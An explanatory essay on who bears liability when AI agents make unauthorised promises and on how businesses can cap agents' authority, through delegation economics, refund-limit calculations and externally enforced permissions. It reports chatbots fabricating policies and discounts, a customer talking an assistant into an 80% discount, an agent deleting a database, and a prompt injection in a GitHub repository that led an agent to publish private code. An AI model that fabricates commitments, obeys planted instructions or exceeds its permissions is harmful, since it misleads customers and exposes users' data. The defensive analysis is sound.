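*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision about a false promise by a company's chatbot, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which heard it as a small claim, did not decide the case on the question of authority. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the decision, the website's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought flights in each direction, for a total of C$1,640.36, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

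Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called the argument remarkable. The phrase was Rivers's description of an argument that the airline had not explained, though press reports sometimes attribute it to the airline. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

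Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Under agency law, the question would have been whether the airline had let customers believe that its chatbot could grant the fare.

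The distinction made little difference to Moffatt, because the damages were roughly the discount the chatbot had promised. It would matter more to the customer with the damaged coat. If the agent's promise didn't change what she did, she lost nothing by believing it, and a claim for misrepresentation would give her little. If the agent had apparent authority, she could hold the shop to the $500, provided the promise met the other requirements of a contract.

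Moffatt had to prove carelessness and reasonable reliance, so PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) goes too far in saying the ruling makes companies liable for whatever their AI systems say on their behalf. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) more cautiously calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada mentioned terms in its contract but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected the airline.

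### Later decisions and laws

In January 2026, a Chinese court rejected a claim based on a chatbot's implausible promise. A man surnamed Liang had asked the chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service. The court ruled that an AI system cannot make legally binding expressions of intent, and added that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for the company, Sixth Tone reports. Neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

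Apparent authority would probably have led to the same result, because a developer that offers a chatbot for looking up information does little to suggest that the chatbot can promise compensation. A shop that sends customers to a refund agent does a great deal to suggest that the agent can. The ruling leaves some doubt about companies that authorise an AI system to make offers, because the court relied partly on the lack of authorisation.

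The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. A shop could therefore no longer blame its agent's autonomy, but could still argue that the customer had tricked the agent. The statute does not settle whether an unauthorised promise creates a contract.

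European legislation has focused on defective products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. The directive makes producers strictly liable for defects in software, including defects that arise as a system learns after release. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

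### When a buyer's agent overspends

A consumer's own agent can exceed its authority too. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent might stay within the budget but choose a non-refundable fare and add travel insurance. The consumer approved only the budget, but retailers such as Target treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

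In the United States, the consumer's position against the bank depends on how the agent paid. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* sets out the rules:

| Payment | When the loss stays with the customer |
|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | The customer gave the agent the credentials, even if it then exceeded its instructions |
| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, though the customer can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
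| Wire transfer or commercial payment order | The bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

A successful credit-card dispute usually leaves the merchant with the loss. None of these rules determines whether the company that provides the agent must compensate its user, which Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* regards as the main unsettled risk. A bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mondaq's article expects many disputes to depend on which party can prove its version of events.

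### Can an AI system be an agent in law?

Under the traditional view of agency law, a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control. It also defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes, which is hard to apply to a language model.

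On the traditional view, an AI agent is a tool, and its acts count as its user's. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, took this position in August 2026 in a dispute over Perplexity's Comet Assistant, which shops on Amazon's website for its users. Amazon had accused Perplexity of violating a federal law against unauthorised computer access. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

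The judges ruled only on computer access and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as in tort. In September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the dispute continues in the lower court, where a judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but allowed those about iPhones and iPads to proceed. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman raises the concern that if the user is the one who acts, a website may sue the user. He notes that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users.

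Other scholars want to adapt agency law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews proposals to amend it to recognise computer programs as agents, and others to treat AI systems as "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons. Kolt uses agency law to examine instructions that leave an agent a lot of discretion. For example, an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on "a retail web platform" must work out which methods its user would permit. This problem doesn't arise with ordinary tools, because they don't interpret instructions or negotiate with outsiders.

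Agency law can make a human agent who exceeds their authority personally liable, but that would be of little use against an AI agent, which has no assets to pay with. Courts may be able to use the more helpful part of agency law without recognising AI systems as agents. They could treat the system as the shop's tool and still require a customer to show that the shop's conduct made it reasonable to believe the promise.

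### When the claimant deceived the agent

An honest customer who relies on a plausible promise has a good case under either approach. The approaches can give different results when the customer obtained the promise by deception. Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服傳「自作主張」生成兩折優惠 英國小店取消訂單 恐陷入法律糾紛* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes such a dispute at a small British company. A customer chatted with its AI assistant for an hour, supposedly to test its arithmetic, praised its answers and turned the conversation to discounts on a hypothetical order. The assistant invented a code for 25% off and eventually raised the discount to 80%. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The company cancelled the order and refunded it, and the customer threatened to sue.

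This account comes from the company owner's Reddit post, and the report does not cover whether the customer sued. The owner said the assistant had no power over financial decisions and staff had to approve every discount. If a court treated the assistant purely as a tool, its offer would be the company's own, as if the owner had typed it. The company would then need a separate defence, such as fraud or a mistake that the customer knew about. Under agency rules, the customer would first have to prove a reasonable belief that the assistant could give the discount, which would be difficult because the customer had spent an hour persuading the assistant to increase it. Negligent misrepresentation would be similarly hard to prove because it requires reasonable reliance.

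One person's deception would not necessarily defeat another person's claim. If an outsider tricked the assistant into offering everyone 30% off, a customer who didn't know about the trick could reasonably think the offer was an ordinary sale.

### What a principal can do

A shop can tell customers about the limit before they start negotiating, for instance with a notice in the chat window that the assistant can approve refunds of up to $100 and only staff can approve more. Anyone who has read the notice would struggle to argue that they reasonably believed a $500 promise. The notice has to be prominent, since having the correct policy one click away did not help Air Canada. Even a prominent notice doesn't protect the shop against errors below the limit, such as an unjustified $80 refund, and dishonest customers can learn from it how much they can safely ask for.

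The way a company presents an agent also matters. In Toronto, Zack Giacomelli received text messages from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", who offered him $27,162.79 for his car. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, the dealer then told him that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the real offer was $20,000. The dealer had meant Quinn only to relay offers from staff, but a customer could easily take it for a salesperson. The dealer honoured the higher offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, so no court considered whether the offer was binding.

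Companies should therefore avoid giving agents human-sounding job titles or titles like "Owner", which Andon Market's website gave Luna. They should also correct an agent that gives itself such a title. Under the Restatement, a business can be liable if it knows that people wrongly believe someone is acting for it and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them. A modest title has limited effect, though, because customers will still expect a "refund assistant" to be able to give refunds.

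A business can also make larger commitments conditional on confirmation by a person. At BMW Toronto, only human employees now present buy-back offers. Confirmation does not help when a payment goes through at once, or when a customer spends money before the answer arrives, as a bereaved traveller might. The agent could also invent the confirmation, so the business should send it from a separate system and tell customers to expect it from that system.

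Insurance can cover some of the remaining losses. Since May 2025, Lloyd's of London has offered policies through a startup called Armilla for claims by customers or others harmed by a faulty AI product, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. As described, the policies pay when somebody sues the business. They might not reimburse a refund that the agent paid to a fraudster, or a promise that the business chose to honour without a lawsuit. They also would not repair a company's reputation. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, made up a rule limiting each subscription to one device. The rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before a co-founder could tell users that it did not exist.

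## How large a limit should be

A shop that caps its agent's refunds at $100 needs a reason to choose that figure over $50 or $500. Raising the cap lets the agent settle more honest claims without staff, but it also increases how much the agent can give away when deceived. Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1977. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) credits Bengt Holmström with first asking how much discretion a principal should give a decision-maker who knows more than the principal but may be biased.

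The usual answer is to let the agent choose but restrict its options. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner 2022) notes that economists have used this result to explain spending caps on managers and price ceilings set by regulators. A principal could instead ask the agent for advice and make the decision herself. But an agent who wants a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal who expects exaggeration will discount even good advice. Dessein (2002) showed that delegating is better than asking for advice when the conflict of interest is small compared with the principal's uncertainty. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park 2026) cites this condition in discussing companies that rely on AI for decisions.

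### The best cap for a biased agent

In the standard case, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agent observes θ, and it prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and θ. An example is a manager who knows what a project needs but always wants to spend a little more. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) use the same uniform distribution and squared losses to compare ways of resolving disputes.

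Without a cap, the agent overshoots by b every time, and the loss is b². With a cap c, it chooses θ + b where the cap allows and c otherwise, so the expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers cases where the agent takes its preferred action, and the second covers cases where the cap prevents it. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives b² = (1 − c)², so the best cap is c = 1 − b. With b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, which binds whenever θ is above 0.8. In those cases the agent's action is 0.9, which equals the average of the right actions.

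| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with a fixed action of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

When the bias b is small, most of the benefit comes from delegation itself, and the cap improves the result by only 13%. At b = 0.3, an uncapped agent does worse than a fixed action, but a capped one does better than either. When b is 0.5 or more, the principal gains nothing by delegating.

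Restricting an agent's options does not always help. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), the agent first has to find out which option is best. Banning the option that looks best at the outset would make the agent investigate more, but would also stop it from choosing that option when it turned out to be right. In this setting, allowing every option is optimal for the principal.

The best cap also depends on how often each value of θ occurs, which a principal may not know. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. It proves that no fixed set of options can reduce this loss below b² when b is at most 0.5, but varying the options at random can. With b = 0.5, for example, the principal could impose an action of 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The worst-case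 expected loss then falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

The best such rule always offers a low default action, excludes a range just above it and, beyond that gap, sometimes allows a further range with random ends. The gap stops the agent from drifting slightly upwards in ordinary cases. A dean might similarly authorise a standard salary offer and permit a much higher range only for an exceptional candidate. The worst-case loss under the best rule is a₀², where

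a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

This is about 0.17 for b = 0.5. For b = 0.1 it is about 0.01% below b², so a principal with a slightly biased agent loses almost nothing by keeping the rules fixed.

### Why fabrication and deception are different

The formulas for the best cap and the worst case both assume an agent that knows the right action and departs from it predictably. An agent that fabricates may not know the right action. For example, it might invent a courier's report and refund a parcel that arrived safely.

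The size of the limit matters more for deception than for a fixed bias, because the deceiver chooses the size of the error. Suppose a biased refund agent always pays $10 too much. It will pay $70 on a $60 claim whether its limit is $100 or $10,000. But if a customer deceives the agent into refunding a loss that never happened, the correct refund is zero and the customer can ask for the full limit, so the possible error grows with the limit.

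Even where AI systems have something like a bias, one number may not describe it. In *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), five AI models chose working hours for fictional workers in 4,500 runs. When told only to serve the worker, they always picked the highest-scoring option. When the instructions added a conflicting goal, Claude mostly kept to the best option, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones, and Qwen moved in both directions. A cap would restrain only the upward errors. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the runs don't show how often one arises in practice.

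### A limit for the refund agent

The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result. Honest refund claims average $40 and follow an exponential distribution, in which larger claims are steadily rarer. About 71% are for $50 or less, 20% are between $50 and $100, and 8% are larger, which is close to the mix of requests at the shop described earlier. The agent settles every claim up to a limit L, and each claim it settles saves $6 of staff time. Staff decide the larger claims on their merits. (If they merely approved whatever the agent proposed, they would hold formal authority while the agent held the real authority.) A share q of claims are successful deceptions, and each takes the full limit. The shop's net gain per claim is

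6(1 − e^(−L/40)) − qL

The first term is the staff time saved and the second is the money lost to deception. Raising the limit by a dollar brings in a few more honest claims but also adds a dollar to every successful deception. The two effects balance when (6/40)e^(−L/40) = q, so the best limit is

L = 40 ln(0.15/q)

With q = 1%, the best limit is about $108, and with q = 0.1% it is about $200. If q is 15% or more, even the first dollar of authority costs more than it saves, so the agent should not issue refunds on its own.

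| Share of successful deceptions (q) | Best limit | Gain per claim at best limit | Gain at $100 | Gain at $200 | Gain at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | $5.76 | $5.41 | $5.76 | $5.50 |
| 1% | $108 | $4.52 | $4.51 | $3.96 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $44 | $1.80 | $0.51 | −$4.04 | −$19.00 |
| 15% | $0 | $0 | −$9.49 | −$24.04 | −$69.00 |

The share q is the fraction of all claims that succeed in deceiving the agent, whereas researchers' tests measure the fraction of attempts that succeed. If 2% of claims are attempts to deceive the agent and half of those attempts work, q is 1%. A shop with few dishonest customers can therefore use an agent that would do badly in a competition, at least until those customers find out about it.

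Setting the limit too high costs more than setting it too low, because the savings cannot exceed $6 per claim while the losses keep growing as the limit rises. With q = 1%, a $50 limit costs 74 cents more per claim than the best limit, and a $500 limit costs $3.52 more.

Fabrication affects the limit differently, because an agent that invents a reason to pay will usually pay the amount of the claim instead of the full limit. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 2% of the claims it settles. Letting it settle a claim of $X saves $6 but loses 0.02X on average, so any claim above $300 should go to staff even if nobody ever deceives the agent. With an error rate of 10%, the threshold is $60. If 1% of claims are successful deceptions, and the agent also wrongly approves another 2% through fabrication, the best limit falls from $108 to about $93.

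### Why a tenfold safer agent does not earn a tenfold limit

Cutting q from 1% to 0.1% makes the agent ten times safer against deception but raises its best limit by only $92 (40 ln 10), from $108 to $200. The increase is small because the agent already settles 93% of honest claims with a $108 limit. With a $200 limit, it settles more than 99%.

If the shop multiplied the limit by ten anyway, to $1,083, each deception would be a tenth as likely but ten times as expensive, so the expected loss to deception would return to the old $1.08 per claim. The shop would save only 40 cents more of staff time. With a $200 limit, it saves 36 of those 40 cents, and its expected loss to deception falls to 20 cents. Most of the benefit of a safer agent therefore comes from losing less money at a similar limit.

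The increase depends on how quickly large claims become rare. For any distribution, the shop should raise the limit until $6 times the density of honest claims at L (the share of claims per dollar of claim size) has fallen to q. If that density were inversely proportional to the cube of the claim's size, large claims would be much more common than in the exponential case, and a tenfold safer agent would earn a limit about 2.2 times as high. A furniture shop's staff might also take longer over a damaged sofa than a damaged lamp. The shop would then save more than $6 on a large claim, which would justify a higher limit.

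### Deceivers who come back

The formula treats each claim as a separate event, but a customer who finds a story that works can use it again. With a limit of $108 per refund, 50 false claims in one night would cost the shop about $5,400. Lowering the limit to $50 would still allow a loss of $2,500 and would send many honest claims to staff. The shop also needs a limit on the total the agent can pay out over a period.

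The volume of honest refunds can guide the size of this budget. With 1,000 claims a month and a limit of $108 per refund, the agent would pay out about $1,000 a day in honest refunds, with a standard deviation of about $230 if claims arrive independently. A daily budget of $1,700, roughly three standard deviations above the average, would rarely interrupt honest refunds and would limit the overnight attack to $1,700.

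Someone still has to look into why the money ran out, because an attacker who could empty the budget every day would take $51,000 in a month. A shared budget also lets attackers cause trouble without making much money, because honest customers must wait for staff once it is used up. A separate budget for each customer avoids this, but only if customers can't easily open new accounts.

Kleiner also finds that a principal should link a biased agent's decisions instead of limiting each one separately. In his main example, there are two independent decisions, and the agent wants both actions to be higher than the principal does. If the bias is 0.5 or more, delegating the decisions separately is useless, as in the standard case, but the principal can still benefit by fixing the sum of the two actions and letting the agent divide it. Although the agent always wants more, the way it divides a fixed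 total reveals which decision needs more. With a smaller bias, the best rule is more complicated than a cap on the sum, because the rate at which the agent may trade one action against the other varies.

We cannot learn anything useful from how a deceived agent divides its budget, because the attacker may be choosing where the money goes. For a refund agent, the total budget limits how much one successful trick can cost.

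### When the share of deceptions is not a fixed number

A higher limit may attract more attempts. Suppose q rises in proportion to the limit and reaches 1% at $108. Raising the limit then increases both the loss from each deception and the number of deceptions, so the best limit falls to about $89. In practice, attempts may not rise so steadily. Refunds of $50 may be too small for anyone to organise a scheme, while a limit of $1,000 could attract professional criminals.

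The shop also has to estimate q. Because the net gain is linear in q, it should use the average of the possible values, weighted by probability, which can be far above the most likely value. Suppose the shop is 95% confident that q is 0.1%, but sees a 5% chance that a new trick has raised it to 15%. The average is about 0.85%, and the best limit is $115 instead of $200. A clean record lowers the estimate, but a new trick may not have appeared in the record yet. A total budget is especially useful because it limits the loss before the shop discovers which value is correct.

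Averages are also a poor guide to losses that would bankrupt the shop. Suppose a permission creates a one in 100,000 chance, on each claim, of a $1 million mistake. The average cost is $10 per claim, which already exceeds the $6 saved. If the shop could not survive losing $1 million, the owner should give the risk even more weight than the average suggests.

Some losses have no obvious price. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database was not spending money, so no refund limit would have applied. Paying money can't recall an email that discloses a customer's address. For such actions, the shop can limit how many records an agent can reach or withhold permission altogether. Park notes that organisations already do something similar for qualities that are hard to measure or write into a contract, such as prudence and fairness. They set rules about what nobody may do and who must review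 exceptions.

### Delegating to a system with different aims

In the refund example, the agent shares the shop's aims and fails only when someone deceives it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should delegate to an AI system whose aims may differ from hers. They consider three things about the system: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its aims match the person's, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach). They assume that the person and the system each hold consistent beliefs and choose whatever they expect to be best by their own standards.

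Herrmann and colleagues first consider universal delegation, in which the principal would hand over any decision. If the principal and agent share the same aims, this requires "total trust", a condition from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect that too. For example, if she learns that the agent expects a supplier's offer to earn at least $1,000, she must expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the condition is stricter if the agent's aims may differ from hers. Whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning the agent's beliefs and aims, the agent must prefer it too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible actions is wide enough.

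Few agents could meet this standard, but delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. A principal may sensibly let an agent decide on bets about rain even though she thinks it is too cautious and would accept some bets it rejects. When both would face the same problems, she should delegate if she expects to lose less from the agent's mistakes than from her own. In one example, Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8. Bob has better information but values the contents differently. Alice would lose an average of 1.67 from her own mistakes and 1.75 from Bob's, so she should decide for herself. If Bob were slightly better informed, delegating could be the better choice.

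Having access to more options can matter more than choosing accurately among them. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, while Bob can open those and two more that contain only gains. They decide equally well, but Bob averages 1.90 per box and Alice 0.67, so Alice should delegate to Bob even if he charges a small fee. Wider access can also include worse options, and a refund cap works by removing some of those.

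To compare people and agents who face different problems, Herrmann and colleagues subtract gains from the cost of mistakes. Missing a gain already counts as a mistake, so this score effectively counts each gain twice and can favour delegation that loses money. In a third example, it favours paying Bob $50 for a decision that raises Alice's average winnings from zero to only about $23. A shop would do better to compare average profits.

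Herrmann and colleagues recommend judging whether an AI system is aligned enough for a given context instead of waiting for perfect alignment. This supports giving the same agent different limits for refunds and stock orders, but does not provide a figure for either. They also suggest that a principal could learn by trial which decisions to delegate, but caution that this works less well as the stakes rise. They acknowledge that real AI systems may lack consistent preferences. A deceived agent is a clear example, because its choices can depend on who spoke to it last.

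### Planning for the best and worst cases

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) does not rely on an estimate of how likely the system is to misbehave. In its model, a designer must decide which patients should receive a risky medical procedure. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI system has data that may identify them, and it either fully shares the designer's goals or tries to do as much harm as possible. The designer's main safeguard is to fix in advance what share of each group the system may treat.

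Suppose 30% of a group of patients would benefit from a treatment, and the payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits and −1 for treating one who doesn't. Without the system, the best choice is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. If the designer lets the system choose which 30% of the group to treat, a helpful system picks exactly the patients who benefit, for an average payoff of 0.3 per person in the group. A hostile system picks only patients who don't benefit, for an average of −0.3. Without the fixed share, it could treat all 70% who don't benefit, for an average of −0.7. Fixing the share therefore cuts the worst loss by more than half without lowering the best payoff.

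Fudenberg and Liang prove that, when the data could be perfectly informative, any improvement in the best case lowers the worst case by an equal amount. A designer who gives more than half the weight to the worst case should therefore ignore the system, and one who gives less than half should rely on it fully. In the refund example, an intermediate limit is best because larger honest claims are rarer, so each further dollar of authority is worth less. By contrast, each additional correct treatment in the medical example is worth the same.

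A designer can improve the trade-off by choosing which data the system sees. In a group where treatment rarely helps, the designer should allow data that strongly identify patients who would benefit, but may withhold data that strongly identify those who would not. A hostile system then can't single out the patients for whom treatment is most certain to fail. The reverse applies in a group where treatment usually helps.

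With the data chosen in this way, the designer should rely on the system first where the known success rate is closest to 50%, because the group average gives the least guidance there. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a hospital with three age groups. Their formulas imply the following cut-offs:

| Age group | Share who need the treatment | Rely on the system unless the worst case has at least this weight |
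|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 96% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 56% |

Assuming that a system always tries to do harm is much more pessimistic than assuming that outsiders deceive it in 1% of cases. But the first assumption is closer to the truth while an attacker controls the agent, so a limit that looks right on average still needs a worst-case check. The data controls are harder to apply, because the designer must know how informative the data could be without knowing what they reveal. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to establish bounds on that informativeness, and what happens if the system is only partly aligned or if the designer can learn from its results over time.

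Their quota is easier to adapt. Suppose 900 of the shop's 1,000 monthly claims are valid, and the shop lets the agent approve at most 900. Even a hostile agent could then pay no more than 100 invalid claims, because only 100 exist. But unlike the hospital's patients, false claims are easy to create. If outsiders added another 500, the same agent could pay 600 invalid claims without exceeding its quota. So a refund quota also needs a dollar budget, which limits the loss however many false claims arrive.

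## Permissions enforced outside the model

A shop can tell its agent never to refund more than $100, or it can use a payment system that rejects any refund above that amount. The instruction is much weaker. It reaches the model as text, mixed with the customer's messages and everything else the agent has read, and the model has to apply it to each request. The agent may forget the instruction, as Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written for Andon Market. It may also reinterpret the limit, for example by deciding that two $90 refunds on the same order comply, or that a $150 goodwill credit is not a refund. A customer may also persuade the agent to ignore it, as a journalist persuaded Claudius to stop charging for snacks.

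The payment system only compares two numbers. It never receives the conversation, so no story about a manager's approval can change the result. This is a hard limit, meaning that software outside the model enforces it and neither persuasion nor a mistake by the agent can lift it. But a hard limit also rejects an honest claim for $101 along with the dishonest ones, so the shop still needs staff who can take over such cases.

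### One refund request, step by step

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a system for setting hard limits on agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent. AWS says a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a rule allows it.

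Suppose the shop uses such a gateway with a limit of $100, and a customer convinces the agent that a manager has approved $400.

1. The model writes a tool call that names the refund tool and gives the order number, the amount of $400 and a reason.
2. The shop's software sends the call to the gateway, together with the login under which the agent is running.
3. The gateway looks for a rule that lets this user make this call. The only rule for refunds requires an amount of $100 or less and does not mention the reason, so the manager's supposed approval has no effect.
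4. The gateway refuses the call, and the payment service never receives it.
5. The software returns the refusal to the model as text. The agent can then pass the case to staff.

A hard limit enforces what somebody wrote, which may differ from what they meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a tool that should allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule it prints permits only amounts below $500. Testing a refund of exactly $500 would reveal the mistake, but testing one of $750, as AWS's *policy integration* guide does, would not. Testing at the exact limit matters more because AWS lets teams write rules in plain English, which its software converts into code.

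The gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent has its own key to the payment service, it can pay $400 without going through the gateway, so the shop should make sure the agent can't access that key. Controls like these assume that every call passes through them. Parkinson and colleagues consider this the most demanding assumption, because tools often hold their own credentials that nobody has listed.

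An agent that operates a whole computer is harder to limit, because a mouse click doesn't contain details that software could check, such as a payment amount. Operators can run it in an isolated environment that restricts which files it can change and which outside addresses it can reach. Anthropic argues that both restrictions are necessary, because an agent under an attacker's control could use unrestricted file access to escape the network limits, or unrestricted network access to send files out.

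### Least privilege

A refund cap doesn't limit the agent's other permissions, such as its access to customer records. The principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, applies to all of them. Under this principle, a program or user should have only the permissions needed to complete the job.

An agent's job changes from one request to the next, so developers and regulators now apply a stricter form of the principle to agents. The permissions cover only the current task, software checks them before each tool call, and only explicit authorisation can widen them. For example, while the shop's agent answers a question about a delivery date, it could read that customer's order and do nothing else. It could use the refund tool only if the customer made a claim, and only for that order. The shop would grant this access through a preset rule or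 a member of staff, never because the agent judged that it needed more access.

Few organisations come close to this. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which people and programs on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Microsoft sells software for managing permissions, and companies may keep some unused permissions for emergencies. Neither figure is about AI agents, but agents typically work on top of these same permissions, so they are likely to inherit the excess.

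Agents don't reliably limit themselves to what they need. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, researchers gave 11 agents 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

Excess permissions matter when someone hijacks the agent. In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A credential limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be fixing a failing program, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. If users have to approve each new permission, they are likely to grant broad permissions to get on with their work.

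### Putting a price on permissions

As a compromise, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which adds prices to the temporary leases described earlier. The agent can borrow permissions only from a set its owner chose in advance, and holding a permission uses up a budget over time. The agent can see the price of each option before choosing, and can save budget by returning a permission early. The organisation's security staff also set a ceiling that bans some permissions and combinations at any price.

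The price per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where w is the power of each borrowed permission, h increases when the agent has made many recent requests, and s increases as the agent gets closer to a banned combination. Parkinson and colleagues suggest setting w at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. If φ is the share of a banned combination that is already present, then s = 1/(1 − φ). For a combination of three properties, s is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The software refuses the third.

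In one example, a coding agent must repair a program in a public repository with a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. Because the agent can read comments from strangers, it already has one of the three banned properties, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change the code raises the rate to 12 units a minute, or 14 with a surcharge for a second request. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six uses 93 units, while borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

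The same agent later reads a malicious comment telling it to collect its user's private code and publish it. It starts borrowing access to one private repository a minute, and the rising price stops it after eight. The owner then receives a single request for 22 more from an agent whose task is to summarise comments. The agent also tries to publish what it found, but the ceiling bans public writing in any session that has combined private data with untrusted text. The ban continues after the agent's access to the repositories ends, because the data may still be in its context.

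These figures come from a simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. Nobody yet knows whether real agents would respond to the prices, or would save budget by leaving tasks unfinished. The budget also limits how much access an agent has and for how long, which doesn't necessarily limit harm. An agent can disclose a file in seconds, and the hijacked agent held access to eight private repositories for at least 11 minutes each. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues recommend a ban or a separate approval for each use.

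### Sources, sinks and forbidden combinations

Other designs try to stop an attacker's text from reaching a powerful action. OpenAI, for example, uses source-sink analysis for ChatGPT. A source is any route by which an attacker can influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to another company. An attack needs both, so developers look for paths that connect them and put a check on each path.

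One such check, Safe Url, detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI says most attempts to steal information fail earlier, because the agent's training leads it to refuse. The company has less confidence in filters that scan incoming text, since the most developed attacks usually get past them. Its article gives neither a success rate for Safe Url nor a count of the legitimate tasks it interrupts, and the check cannot protect a user who confirms a transmission by mistake.

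Source-sink analysis helps a refund agent less. The shop can stop a courier's web page from triggering a refund, but the customer's message is also a source, and the agent has to consider that message to decide whether to pay.

A simpler approach is to ban dangerous combinations of access. Willison calls private data, untrusted content and communication with outsiders the "lethal trifecta", because an agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it out. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something.

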